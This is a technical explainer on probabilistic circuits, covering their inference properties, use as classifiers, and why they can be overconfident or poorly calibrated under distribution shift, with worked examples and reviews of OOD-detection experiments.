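# Probabilistic Circuits under Distribution Shift: Overconfidence and Uncertainty Estimates

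## Probabilistic circuits, distribution shift and the ways of measuring uncertainty

A probabilistic circuit is a graph that represents a joint probability distribution. Simple distributions, mostly over single variables, sit at the bottom. Additions and multiplications combine them into one number at the top, which is the probability of the input (for continuous data, its probability density). *Probabilistic Circuits* (Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, 2020) grouped under this name several models that had been developed separately, including arithmetic circuits, cutset networks and sum-product networks. Their main attraction is exact inference. A circuit with the right structure can compute the exact probability of part of an input in time proportional to the size of the graph. Variational autoencoders and normalizing flows, two widely used kinds of generative model, have no efficient exact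 way to do this.

Exact inference also encouraged the belief that circuits recognise inputs unlike their training data, which Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018) stated in nearly those words in *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks*. Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*. They found that circuit classifiers were overconfident on unfamiliar images, and as a remedy they derived a formula for how dropout, the random removal of connections, affects a circuit's output. How well the remedy works depends a good deal on the measure used, and the literature uses "robust" and "uncertain" for several different quantities.

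### Leaves, products and sums

A circuit has three types of node. A leaf holds a simple distribution, such as a single probability for a yes/no variable or a Gaussian for a continuous one. A product node multiplies the values of its children. A sum node takes a weighted average of its children's values, with non-negative weights that add up to one. For an input x, the value of node n is therefore:

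- leaf: p_n(x) = f_n(x), the leaf's own distribution
- product: p_n(x) = ∏ p_c(x), over the children c
- sum: p_n(x) = Σ θ_c p_c(x), over the children c with weights θ_c

To evaluate a circuit one starts at the leaves and works upwards, computing each node once. The cost grows with the number of edges.

Product nodes express independence, and sum nodes express mixtures. A sum node with two children behaves like a hidden coin flip that decides which child generates the data. *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (Shao and Liu, 2026) makes this choice explicit as a discrete hidden variable Z, with one state for each child. Summing Z out gives back the original circuit.

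A very small example carries most of what follows. Take two yes/no variables, X1 and X2, and a root that is a sum node with weights 0.6 and 0.4 over two products. In the first product, P(X1=1) = 0.9 and P(X2=1) = 0.8. In the second, P(X1=1) = 0.2 and P(X2=1) = 0.3. For the input (1,1) the first product gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the root gives

p(1,1) = 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.432 + 0.024 = 0.456.

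The same arithmetic gives 0.164 for (1,0), 0.144 for (0,1) and 0.236 for (0,0), and the four values add up to one.

X1 and X2 are independent within each product but dependent in the whole circuit. The overall probability of X2=1 is 0.60, but it rises to about 0.74 once X1=1 is known, because X1=1 makes it more likely that the hidden coin picked the first product. All dependence between variables in a circuit with single-variable leaves arises this way.

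### What the structural properties make computable

A circuit needs restrictions on its graph to guarantee that the value at its root is a probability and can be marginalised efficiently. These restrictions concern the scope of each node, which is the set of variables that appear somewhere below it. A circuit is smooth if all children of each sum node have the same scope. It is decomposable if the scopes of any two children of a product node have no variable in common.

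With both properties in place, marginalising is almost trivial. To ignore a variable, set every leaf over that variable to one and evaluate the circuit as usual. In the example, ignoring X2 leaves

p(X1=1) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62,

which matches the long way round, 0.456 + 0.164. The shortcut works because a sum over X2 passes straight through a sum node, and at a product node it touches only the one child that contains X2. A conditional probability is a ratio of two such results: p(X2=1 | X1=1) = 0.456 / 0.62 ≈ 0.74.

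Summing out variables by setting their leaves to one can give the wrong total if a circuit isn't decomposable or smooth. Suppose a product node multiplies two leaves over the same variable X1, which violates decomposability, and the leaves give a yes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The true total over both values of X1 is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, but setting both leaves to one gives 1. A sum node that mixes a leaf over X1 alone with a leaf over X2 alone violates smoothness. Its values over the four possible inputs add up to 2, but setting both leaves to one again gives 1.

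Marginal inference is #P-hard for probabilistic models in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. In the background section of *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, Leland and Choi (2025) note that it takes linear time for smooth and decomposable circuits. They then prove that, unless P = NP, such circuits of polynomial size cannot approximate every distribution to within a small fixed error. Exact inference in a circuit gives exact probabilities under the circuit's own distribution, which may differ from the one that produced the data.

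Structured decomposability is stricter than decomposability because all product nodes must split their variables according to one shared tree, called a vtree. Over three variables, a circuit in which one product separates X1 from {X2, X3} while another separates {X1, X2} from X3 is decomposable but not structured-decomposable. This restriction makes it possible to multiply circuits efficiently. *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi et al., 2021) proves that if two circuits p and q split their variables compatibly, their product can be built as a decomposable circuit in time proportional to |p| × |q|, where |p| is the number of edges in p. Without compatibility, the task is #P-hard. A structured-decomposable circuit is compatible with itself, so it can be multiplied with itself in this way. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.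 *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Mauá et al., 2024) shows that some circuits without it can still be multiplied with themselves, provided that at most one child of each sum node is non-zero for any complete input, a property called determinism.

Why would anyone want to multiply a circuit by itself? One reason is that the product yields averages of likelihoods. What likelihood does the example circuit give, on average, to inputs drawn from its own distribution? The answer is the sum of p(x)² over all inputs, and one can compute it without listing the inputs, by pairing the components:

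- first with first: 0.36 × 0.82 × 0.68 ≈ 0.2007
- first with second, counted twice: 2 × 0.24 × 0.26 × 0.38 ≈ 0.0474
- second with second: 0.16 × 0.68 × 0.58 ≈ 0.0631

The total is 0.311. The paired computation saves no work with four inputs, but it still runs with hundreds of pixels, when there are too many possible inputs to list. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) uses averages of this kind to build a statistical test from the trained circuit alone, with no held-out data.

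### From a distribution to a classifier

To classify, one gives the circuit a separate root for each class. The root for class y outputs p(x | y), the likelihood of the input among members of that class, and Bayes' rule turns the outputs into class probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′),

where p(y) is the prior share of class y and the sum runs over all classes y′. The example circuit needs only a change of labels. Let its two products be the roots for classes A and B, with priors 0.6 and 0.4. For the input (1,1) the probability of A is then 0.432 / 0.456 ≈ 0.947. The denominator is the old root value, which is the likelihood of the input with the class summed out.

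Much of the experimental work uses two architectures. One is the random tensorized sum-product network (RAT-SPN) of Peharz and colleagues, who generated the graph at random instead of learning it from data. Their procedure splits the variables into two random halves, splits each half again down to a depth D, and repeats the whole process R times from the full set. Each smallest group of variables gets I leaf distributions, each intermediate group S sum nodes, and the full set one root per class. At each split, product nodes combine every node of one half with every node of the other. Ventola and colleagues used D = R = 5 and S = I = 20. Because the repetitions split the variables differently, a RAT-SPN with R > 1 is generally not structured-decomposable.

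The circuit is trained by gradient descent, like a neural network. The loss is λ times the cross-entropy classification loss plus (1 − λ) times the negative log-likelihood per variable. At λ = 0 the circuit is a density model that can also classify, while at λ = 1 the objective rewards only correct class probabilities, not a good fit to the inputs.

A hidden Chow-Liu tree (HCLT) takes its structure from the data. *Lossless Compression with Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) starts with a Chow-Liu tree, which links the observed variables according to their strongest pairwise dependencies. It then replaces each observed variable in the tree with a hidden variable that has M possible states, and attaches the observed variable to its hidden counterpart. The resulting circuit is smooth and structured-decomposable. In principle, more states allow more dependence, because a hidden variable with M states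 can carry at most log₂ M bits between the two groups of variables it separates. Shao and Liu trained HCLTs with 16 to 2,048 states on small crops from ImageNet32, a collection of shrunken photographs. The dependence that the circuits learned grew by only about 0.23 bits with each doubling of the number of states. At 2,048 states it averaged 3.62 bits, against a ceiling of 11 and an estimated lower bound of 8.37 bits in the data. Even a large HCLT therefore misses much of the dependence between parts of a photograph, which matters when its likelihood is used to test whether an input is familiar.

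### Distribution shift, and three separate goals

Distribution shift means that the inputs at deployment come from a different distribution than the training data. An input is in-distribution if it was drawn from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. This definition depends on an input's source, which can't always be determined from the input itself. For example, the pair (1,1) could come from either the example circuit or two fair coins.

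Ventola and colleagues test three kinds of shift:

- Another dataset. They train on SVHN, photographs of house numbers, and test on CIFAR-100, CINIC and LSUN, which contain objects and scenes. No correct answer exists among the classes that the circuit has.
- Gradual perturbation. They train on upright handwritten digits from MNIST and rotate the test digits from 0 to 90 degrees in steps of five.
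- Corruption. They degrade the SVHN test images in 15 ways, such as simulated frost, altered brightness and Gaussian noise, each at five levels of severity.

Perturbed and corrupted images still have a correct label, at least until the damage becomes extreme. An adversary who chooses the most harmful perturbation poses a harder problem than any of these tests.

A classifier under distribution shift can be judged on accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Accuracy means giving the right label. This is a sensible goal when a house-number classifier is given an image obscured by frost, but not when it is given a photograph of a sofa, which has no right label. Calibration means that probabilities match frequencies. Among inputs to which a calibrated classifier gives 0.8 for its chosen class, that class is correct 80% of the time. OOD detection means separating unfamiliar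 inputs from familiar ones, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly.

Success at one goal does not guarantee success at the others. A classifier that labels 60% of heavily rotated digits correctly, and assigns probability 0.6 to each of its predictions, is calibrated on those digits but not very accurate. Whether its probabilities can also be used to detect rotation depends on the probabilities it assigns to upright digits. The goals can also conflict. If a classifier were so robust that rotation did not change its class probabilities, those probabilities could not be used to detect rotation.

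Calibration also does not follow from a good fit to the joint distribution. Maximum-likelihood training fits the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and the class probabilities are a by-product. ICLR Blogposts' *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* describes this mismatch as a source of systematic error. Leland and Choi prove that a circuit can be close to the true distribution overall and still have badly wrong conditional probabilities. This can happen because rare inputs contribute almost nothing to the overall fit. For example, if a group of inputs has a total probability of 0.001, a model can give all of them the wrong class with near certainty, and its probability for any event will still be off by no more than 0.001.

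### Scores for a single input

The root likelihood is the probability or density that the whole circuit assigns to an input. A low value is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar input. With continuous data it is a density, so it can exceed one. For example, a Gaussian leaf with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 gives about 2.4 at the point 1.1. A root likelihood therefore means little on its own, and one has to compare it with the values for other inputs, usually on a logarithmic scale. For a classifier, the natural choice is the denominator in Bayes' rule, which sums over the classes.

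Predictive entropy depends only on the class probabilities. Its formula is −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x), over the classes y. (Ventola and colleagues print it without the minus sign, evidently a slip.) It is zero when one class gets probability one, and it peaks when all classes are equally likely, at one bit for two classes. Here are both scores for the example circuit, with its two products as classes A and B:

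| Input (X1, X2) | Root likelihood | Probability of class A | Predictive entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.456 | 0.947 | 0.30 |
| (0,0) | 0.236 | 0.051 | 0.29 |
| (1,0) | 0.164 | 0.659 | 0.93 |
| (0,1) | 0.144 | 0.333 | 0.92 |

The two scores broadly agree here but do not rank the inputs identically. The circuit gives (0,0) about half the likelihood of (1,1), but the two inputs have nearly equal entropies.

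Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model. More data reduces the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. If the numbers in the example circuit are exactly right, the 0.93 bits at (1,0) are purely aleatoric, since the two classes overlap there. But estimating those numbers from twenty observations could produce the same circuit, and so the same 0.93 bits, as estimating them from twenty million. Predictive entropy from one fixed circuit therefore doesn't reflect how much data was used to estimate it. Ventola and colleagues want to measure the epistemic part and use the variance under dropout as a stand-in. They still report most of their results as predictive entropy, though they concede that this measure may not be the best choice.

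### Grading a detector

A threshold turns a score into a detector that flags inputs as OOD. The false-positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs it flags, and detection power is the share of OOD inputs it flags. Neither number means much alone, because a detector that flags every input has perfect power but a false-positive rate of 100%.

Suppose the shifted data for the example circuit are two fair coin flips, so that all four inputs are equally likely, and a detector flags any input with a root likelihood below 0.2. It flags (1,0) and (0,1). Its false-positive rate is 0.164 + 0.144, or about 31%, and its power is 50%, so it is a poor detector. Flagging every input with more than half a bit of predictive entropy selects the same two inputs and therefore performs equally poorly.

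The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. In the example, scoring by low likelihood gives about 0.63 and scoring by high entropy gives about 0.57, so likelihood does slightly better even though the two detectors tied at the thresholds above. The AUROC can also fall below 0.5. If the shifted source produced only (1,1), the likelihood score would have an AUROC of 0.23, because it would rank every shifted input among the most familiar.

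Some detectors judge a whole batch of inputs from one source instead of a single input. Their false-positive rate is the share of in-distribution batches that they flag, and their power is the share of shifted batches that they flag. Bhumika K and colleagues use a hypothesis test as their batch detector. The null hypothesis is that the batch comes from the circuit's own distribution, and the test rejects it when a distance between the batch and the circuit exceeds a threshold. The significance level is the intended false-positive rate. The actual rate can differ, for instance when the threshold is based on an approximation, as theirs is.

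Distribution shift is much easier to detect in a batch of inputs than in a single input. The example circuit gives its own samples an average likelihood of 0.311 and the output of two fair coins an average of 0.25. Individual likelihoods have a standard deviation of about 0.136, more than twice the gap between these averages, so the detector is close to useless on single inputs. The average over 100 inputs has a standard error of about 0.014, which makes the gap about four and a half standard errors, and the detector hardly ever misses. Results for batches and single inputs therefore do not belong in the same ranking.

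Ventola and colleagues report an "AUC" that differs from AUROC because it uses only OOD inputs. They sweep the entropy threshold over its range, record the share of OOD inputs flagged at each setting, and take the area under that curve. They call this share precision, but in the terms used here it is detection power. A classifier with high entropy on every input would therefore score very well, and only their separate curves for in-distribution data can rule that out.

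## The mathematical argument: why exact inference does not prevent overconfidence

There was a reasonable argument for believing that circuits would cope with unfamiliar data. A neural classifier trained with cross-entropy estimates only p(y | x), the probability of a label given an input, and not how plausible the input itself is. A circuit represents the joint density p(x, y), so it also gives every input a likelihood. Because this density integrates to one, a circuit that puts most of its probability on images of house numbers has little left for images of sofas. The circuit also computes every conditional probability exactly. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) adds that, according to decision theory, the true joint distribution and exact inference together yield the decision with the lowest expected loss.

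Although all of this is correct, a circuit can be almost certain of a wrong label on an input unlike anything in its training data.

### Exact answers from an approximate model

The decision-theoretic argument requires the true joint distribution, but a trained circuit provides only an estimate of it, as Peharz acknowledges. Exact inference does not correct errors in that estimate.

The small example circuit gives class A a probability of 0.947 for the input (1,1). Suppose the circuit estimates P(X1=1) in class B as 0.2, but the true value is 0.6. The correct probability of A is then 0.432 / 0.504, or about 0.857. Exact inference still returns 0.947, because it avoids approximation error but does not correct the wrong estimate.

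Peharz also cites Dutch book arguments, which prove that a bettor whose odds violate the laws of probability will accept some combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. A circuit's probabilities always obey these laws, but a forecaster who announces a 99% chance of rain in the desert every morning also obeys them. Peharz treats the Dutch book test as a sanity check that doesn't establish whether a betting strategy is good.

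### How small differences add up to near certainty

By the chain rule of probability, the log-likelihood of an input under a class is a sum with one term per variable:

log p(x | y) = Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, y).

With equal priors, the log-odds between two classes are therefore the number of variables times the average log-likelihood difference per variable. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If class A fits each value about 1% better than class B, the gap is 0.01 nats per value (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits). The total gap is then 30.7 nats, and the odds in favour of class A are e^30.7, or about 2 × 10^13 to one.

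This calculation does not depend on how well either class fits the input. Suppose the training images have an average log-likelihood of −3 nats per value, while a photograph of a sofa gets −10.00 under class A and −10.01 under class B. Both classes fit the photograph very poorly, with total log-likelihoods more than 20,000 nats below the training average. Class A still gets a probability of about 1 − 5 × 10^−14, and the predictive entropy is around 2 × 10^−12 bits.

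The low overall likelihood could have served as a warning, but Bayes' rule cancels it. Suppose we add to the example circuit a third variable X3 that is independent of the class and takes the value 1 with probability 0.001. For the input (1,1,1), both class likelihoods are a thousand times smaller than for (1,1), and the root likelihood falls from 0.456 to 0.000456. The factor of 0.001 appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule, so the probability of class A stays at 0.947.

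If 3,072 values really are independent clues, and each slightly favours class A, then near certainty is the correct conclusion. But neighbouring pixels are far from independent. In the extreme case, all 3,072 values are copies of a single measurement, which justifies odds of only 1.01 to one. A circuit that multiplies the odds from each value as if the values were independent gets odds of 2 × 10^13 to one. This is also a practical concern, because Shao and Liu found that even large hidden Chow-Liu trees miss much of the dependence between parts of a photograph.

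Even if an unfamiliar image favours neither class consistently, the differences can add up to a large total. If they are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28 nats. Only about 6% of inputs would then get a probability below 0.9 for the favoured class. If each difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats instead, the share rises to about 31%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how much the two classes differ on individual pixels.

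The RAT-SPN architecture also limits the effect. Its class roots are sum nodes over the same product nodes and differ only in their weights, so the likelihood ratio between two classes can never exceed the largest ratio between their weights for any one child. If the child with the largest ratio has weight 0.01 under class A and 0.0001 under class B, the odds for A over B cannot exceed 100 to one. Log-likelihoods are still summed over pixels one level lower, in the children. On an unfamiliar image, a child that fits badly can still easily have a log-likelihood dozens of nats above the others, and its weights then determine the class probabilities. The classifier's confidence there depends on how much the weights differ between classes after training, and a strong classification loss favours large differences.

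The same thing happens in queries that don't involve classes, such as filling in the missing half of an image. Peharz shows that conditioning a sum node on observed values multiplies each weight by that child's likelihood for those values, then rescales the weights to sum to one. With hundreds of observed pixels, nearly all the weight can go to one child that fits only slightly less badly than its siblings.

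### Why a high likelihood is no guarantee

Rejecting inputs with low p(x) before trusting p(y | x) would catch the sofa above, but it doesn't work in general because an unfamiliar input can have a very high likelihood.

Take a single product node over 3,072 standard Gaussian leaves, which is a valid circuit. Its log-density is

log p(x) = −(3,072 / 2) log 2π − ‖x‖² / 2,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared values. The mode, the point of highest density, is the input with every value at zero, and its log-density is about −2,823 nats. In a random sample each squared value averages one, so ‖x‖² is close to 3,072 and the log-density is close to −4,359 nats. The mode is thus about 1,536 nats above a typical sample. Log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, which puts the mode 39 standard deviations above their average.

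Yet samples almost never fall near the mode, because the region around it has so little volume. The chance that a sample lands within half the usual distance of the mode is below 10^−424. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball with half the radius has 2^−3,072 of the volume, or about e^−2,129. The density inside the smaller ball is higher by a factor of at most e^1,536, which is far too small to make up for the lost volume.

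If the values are pixel intensities measured from their average, the mode is one featureless image, and a detector that rejects low likelihoods would accept it because no input has a higher likelihood. Much milder shifts also raise the likelihood. Multiplying every value of a typical sample by 0.9, which slightly reduces contrast, raises its log-density by about 292 nats, or more than seven standard deviations. The detector would therefore rank practically all of these faded samples above genuine ones.

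The problem also occurs with discrete variables. For 3,072 independent coins that each land heads with probability 0.9, the most probable outcome is all heads. A typical outcome has about 307 tails, and its log-probability is 675 nats lower.

This suggests a different criterion, typicality. An input is typical if its log-likelihood is close to the average for samples from the model. More precisely, for some small tolerance ε,

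| −log p(x) / D − H / D | ≤ ε,

where D is the number of variables and H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the model's own samples. For the Gaussian, H / D is about 1.42 nats. With ε = 0.05 the typical set contains about 99.99% of samples and excludes the mode, which misses the average by 0.5 nats per value. A typicality test is two-sided, so it rejects inputs that fit suspiciously well along with those that fit badly.

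This test would reject the featureless image and the faded samples, but it would miss other unusual inputs. An input with all 3,072 values equal to one also has ‖x‖² = 3,072, so its log-density is typical even though it is just as featureless as the mode. Any test based only on p(x) reduces the whole input to one number, and many strange inputs share that number with ordinary ones. How often trained models fail in these ways is a separate question, but *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) reports one case in which a normalizing flow gave blends of two photographs a slightly higher average likelihood than the photographs themselves.

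### Why fitting the joint distribution does not calibrate the conditionals

So far the circuit's training has played little part in the argument. It makes matters worse, because the joint likelihood gives the label hardly any weight. Fetaya and colleagues split the loss into two terms:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x).

If a model ignores the classes and gives each of C labels the same probability, the second term is log C, or 3.3 bits for ten classes. Their flow for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, needed about 3.47 bits for each of 3,072 values, or roughly 10,700 bits per image. Replacing the uniform label probabilities with perfect predictions would reduce this loss by about 0.03%.

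Their results fit the arithmetic. The flow trained without an extra classification loss labelled 56.8% of the test images correctly. Adding such a loss raised accuracy to 83.2%, but it also raised the negative log-likelihood from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per value. The much more accurate classifier therefore had the lower log-likelihood, by about 215 bits per image.

Maximum likelihood penalises confident mistakes through log p(y | x), and the penalty has no upper limit. If a model favours the wrong class by log-odds of 30.7 nats on one image in ten, those errors add about 3.1 nats per image to its loss, more than the 2.3 nats it would lose by ignoring the classes. But an improvement of 0.001 nats per pixel value in log p(x) offsets the entire penalty. When a model is too limited to fit everything, the optimiser will therefore usually improve the fit to the pixels instead.

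The RAT-SPN loss divides the log-likelihood by the number of variables. With equal weights on the loss's two parts, the label counts roughly 3,000 times as much as it does in the plain joint likelihood. This corrects the label's small influence only for inputs like the training data, because the loss has no term for other kinds of input.

A good fit to the joint distribution does not guarantee accurate class probabilities. Maximum likelihood reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and Leland and Choi use a standard inequality to show that a small divergence limits the total variation distance, which is the largest error in the probability of any event. The bound is √(KL / 2). It reaches one, and so becomes uninformative, at a divergence of 2 nats, which for a small colour image is about 0.00065 nats per value. Even if the bound is small, class probabilities can still be badly wrong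 on rare inputs, because these inputs hardly affect the distance.

Deep learning models, like circuits, can be poorly calibrated after maximum-likelihood training. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2021), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, note that the share of true outcomes falling within a model's 90% intervals is typically not 90%.

### Checking and repairing calibration after training

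Maternus Herold and Konstantin von Gaisberg-Helfenberg propose a check and a repair for circuits in their 2026 article for ICLR Blogposts. The check is the probability integral transform (PIT), and it applies when the predicted quantity x is continuous. For each pair (x_i, y_i) in a held-out recalibration set, one computes

z_i = F(x_i | y_i),

the probability that the circuit gives to values no larger than x_i, given y_i. If the conditional distributions are right, the z_i are uniform between 0 and 1. The calibration error is the distance between their empirical distribution and the uniform one. Circuits suit this check well because they can compute F exactly.

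Suppose a circuit predicts a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 when the true standard deviation is 2. Its 90% interval runs from −1.64 to 1.64 and contains only about 59% of the outcomes. The other 41% produce PIT values below 0.05 or above 0.95, so a histogram of the PIT values has the U shape characteristic of overconfidence. Predictions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle.

PIT values can be uniform even when the conditionals are wrong. A model that ignores y and always predicts the overall distribution of x passes the check, because the check pools all values of y.

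The repair, which Herold and von Gaisberg-Helfenberg call Probabilistic Calibrated Circuits, passes x through a function g before it enters the trained circuit:

p_cal(x, y) = p(g(x), y) · |g′(x)|.

The factor |g′(x)| keeps the total probability at one. In the Gaussian example, the right choice is g(x) = x / 2, which changes the predicted standard deviation from 1 to the correct 2. They choose g to make the PIT values as uniform as possible, and state that for suitable g the result is again a valid circuit. This holds for an increasing g that acts on one variable, because replacing each leaf density f(x) over that variable by f(g(x)) · g′(x) gives another density over the same variable. The sums, products and scopes stay the same, so the circuit remains smooth and decomposable.

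How much would this help with the overconfidence derived above? For class labels, very little. If y is the class, the factor |g′(x)| cancels in Bayes' rule and leaves

p_cal(y | x) = p(y | g(x)).

The repaired circuit gives x the class probabilities that the old circuit gave to g(x). If the old circuit's probabilities were close to zero or one almost everywhere, the repaired circuit's are too. The method corrects the predicted spread of continuous quantities, but a classifier's probabilities need a different correction.

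It is also less flexible than ordinary quantile recalibration, which replaces F with F_Z(F), where F_Z is the observed distribution of the PIT values (*Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, 2024). That correction adapts to each predicted distribution, whereas g treats a given x the same way for every y. If the circuit is too narrow for some values of y and too wide for others, no single g can fix both.

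Distribution shift adds a further difficulty because the recalibration set predates the shift. If g(x) = x / 2 is fitted to data with a standard deviation of 2, and the standard deviation then doubles to 4, the 90% interval again contains 59% of outcomes.

Herold and von Gaisberg-Helfenberg give neither the proof nor any experimental results, and refer readers to an upcoming publication that does not appear to be public as of October 2026. The size of the improvement on real data is therefore unknown. A related method for normalizing flows is better documented. *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2025) rescales the distance of the flow's hidden Gaussian vector from the origin, keeps an explicit density as the circuit method does, and provides error bounds for finite samples.

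### How far the derivations reach

Fetaya and colleagues take the theoretical argument furthest by constructing a nearly perfect generative classifier that makes confident mistakes its likelihood cannot reveal. Almost all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and almost all of class 1 lies much further out. Both classes also have a tiny share of their probability inside the ball, where class 0 is much more common. The model represents the distribution of class 1 exactly, but simplifies class 0 by spreading its probability evenly over the ball and the shell together.

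Suppose there are 3,072 dimensions, the shell is 0.01 thick, and the shares inside the ball are 10^−5 for class 0 and 10^−8 for class 1. The true odds inside the ball are then 1,000 to one for class 0. But the shell and ball together have about 2 × 10^13 times the volume of the ball, so the model puts almost no class 0 probability inside the ball, and its odds there are about 190,000 to one for class 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between model and truth is below 0.0001 nats in either direction. An adversary can take nearly any member of class 0, move it inwards by at most 0.01, and obtain a confident wrong label. The move also raises the likelihood under the model, so a detector that looks for low likelihood does not flag the altered input.

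This rules out any general guarantee that a close enough fit prevents confident, undetectable mistakes. However, the data are contrived and an adversary picks the inputs, so the problem may be less severe on real images.

The same reservation applies to the sums over pixels, because the gap of 0.01 nats was an assumption. If the classes of a trained circuit gave an unfamiliar image almost the same likelihood, its class probabilities would be suitably uncertain. How often that happens on real data has to be measured. Ventola and colleagues tested one circuit and found that an entropy threshold that accepted 95% of house numbers flagged only 24% of LSUN scenes. *PeTeR* (Ciotinga, Dai and Choi, 2026) describes likelihood-trained circuits as prone to overfitting and fragile generalisation. Results from other generative models are more encouraging. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*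 (2025) reports that classifiers built on p(x | y), including diffusion models, have significant advantages on realistic distribution-shift benchmarks. However, those models are not circuits, and a classifier can label shifted images well while remaining overconfident about images that have no right label.

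## Experiments that score inputs by their likelihood

Peharz and colleagues claimed in 2018 that a circuit recognises foreign data by the likelihood it assigns to the input, p(x). They did not test whether its class probabilities become less certain on such data. Rejecting inputs with a low likelihood is an older idea than circuits. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cite a 1994 paper by Bishop for it.

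### Handwritten digits against house numbers

Peharz and colleagues took the RAT-SPN with the best validation accuracy on MNIST and trained it for another 20 epochs with λ = 0.2, so that it would also fit the inputs. The resulting circuit labelled 97.58% of the test digits correctly, slightly below the 98.19% of their best classifier.

Peharz and colleagues then computed the log-likelihoods of MNIST test digits, SVHN house numbers converted to small greyscale images, and handwritten digits from SEMEION. Histograms of these values showed a clear difference between MNIST and the other two sets. They called the result striking but gave no AUROC or error rate, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with later work.

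A RAT-SPN's p(x) is the sum of the outputs of its class roots, so as a control they also tested whether summing the outputs of an ordinary neural network would work equally well. The histograms of this "mock-likelihood" for familiar and foreign images overlapped heavily. The control shows that the signal depends on the circuit being a density model, but it doesn't show that the neural network fails to detect foreign images, because nobody would normally use this sum to detect them. In a fairer comparison in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), a neural network trained on MNIST, with Monte Carlo dropout, scored about 98 out of 100 at detecting SVHN and between 84 and 95, depending on the measure, at detecting SEMEION.

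These test sets are fairly easy. SEMEION digits reach the edge of the image while MNIST digits have an empty margin, so a detector can tell them apart just by checking for ink near the border.

The circuit's leaves suggest how it detects such differences. Peharz and colleagues fixed the variance of every Gaussian leaf at one, because training the variances gave worse results. If one multiplies out all the sums and products, the circuit becomes a huge mixture of Gaussians over 784 pixels, each with variance one in every direction. Its log-likelihood then satisfies

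log p(x) ≤ −(784 / 2) log 2π − d² / 2,

where d is the distance from the image to the nearest mean in the mixture. The first term is about −720 nats. The likelihood is thus close to a measure of distance from a large stock of learned templates. MNIST images are mostly black and house numbers mostly aren't, so the background alone probably accounts for much of the distance.

Peharz and colleagues also looked for odd images within the MNIST test set. They picked two thresholds by eye, which cut off roughly the least likely 5% and the most likely 5% of the digits. The unlikely digits looked peculiar, and the researchers could not read two of them. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, the unlikely images were low in contrast and filled the whole frame. These examples are only suggestive, but the images come from the same source as the training data, so a change of dataset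 cannot explain the low likelihoods.

Another result in the same paper probably helped give circuits their reputation for robustness. When Peharz and colleagues deleted random pixels from the test digits, the circuit trained with λ = 0.2 lost accuracy slowly, and with more than 60% of the pixels missing it was far more accurate than a neural network. But summing out the missing pixels requires knowing which ones they are, and the classifier isn't given information about which pixels to ignore in a frosted or rotated image.

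### Random forests turned into circuits

The first of these experiments with AUROC figures used a different kind of circuit, built from a random forest. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of tests to its features, and a random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. *Joints in Random Forests* (Correia, Peharz and de Campos, 2020) showed how to convert a trained tree into a circuit. Each test becomes a sum node, whose weights are the shares of training examples at that node that took each branch. Each endpoint of the tree gets a density, fitted to the training examples that reach it and restricted to the corresponding region of inputs. A sum node over the converted trees then gives one joint distribution for the whole forest.

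In their smaller experiment, they trained one model on chemical measurements of white wines and another on those of red wines, to predict whether a wine's quality score was at least 6. They checked whether each model's p(x) could separate unseen wines of its own colour from wines of the other colour. The AUROCs were 0.988 and 0.983. A Gaussian kernel density estimator, which simply places a small Gaussian around every training example, achieved 0.987 and 0.985.

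For images, the training data was MNIST and the foreign data was SVHN and SEMEION, as in the 2018 experiment. The AUROC was 0.992 for the circuit's likelihood, 0.977 for the kernel density estimator, and 0.943 for the entropy of the random forest's class probabilities.

The circuit was the best of the three on images, though a very basic density estimator came close and did equally well on wine. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Joints in Random Forests* (2020), one reviewer objected that the submitted version tested outlier detection on only one dataset and compared the method only with the kernel density estimator. The same reviewer pointed to isolation forests, a popular outlier detection method, but the published comparison still doesn't include them.

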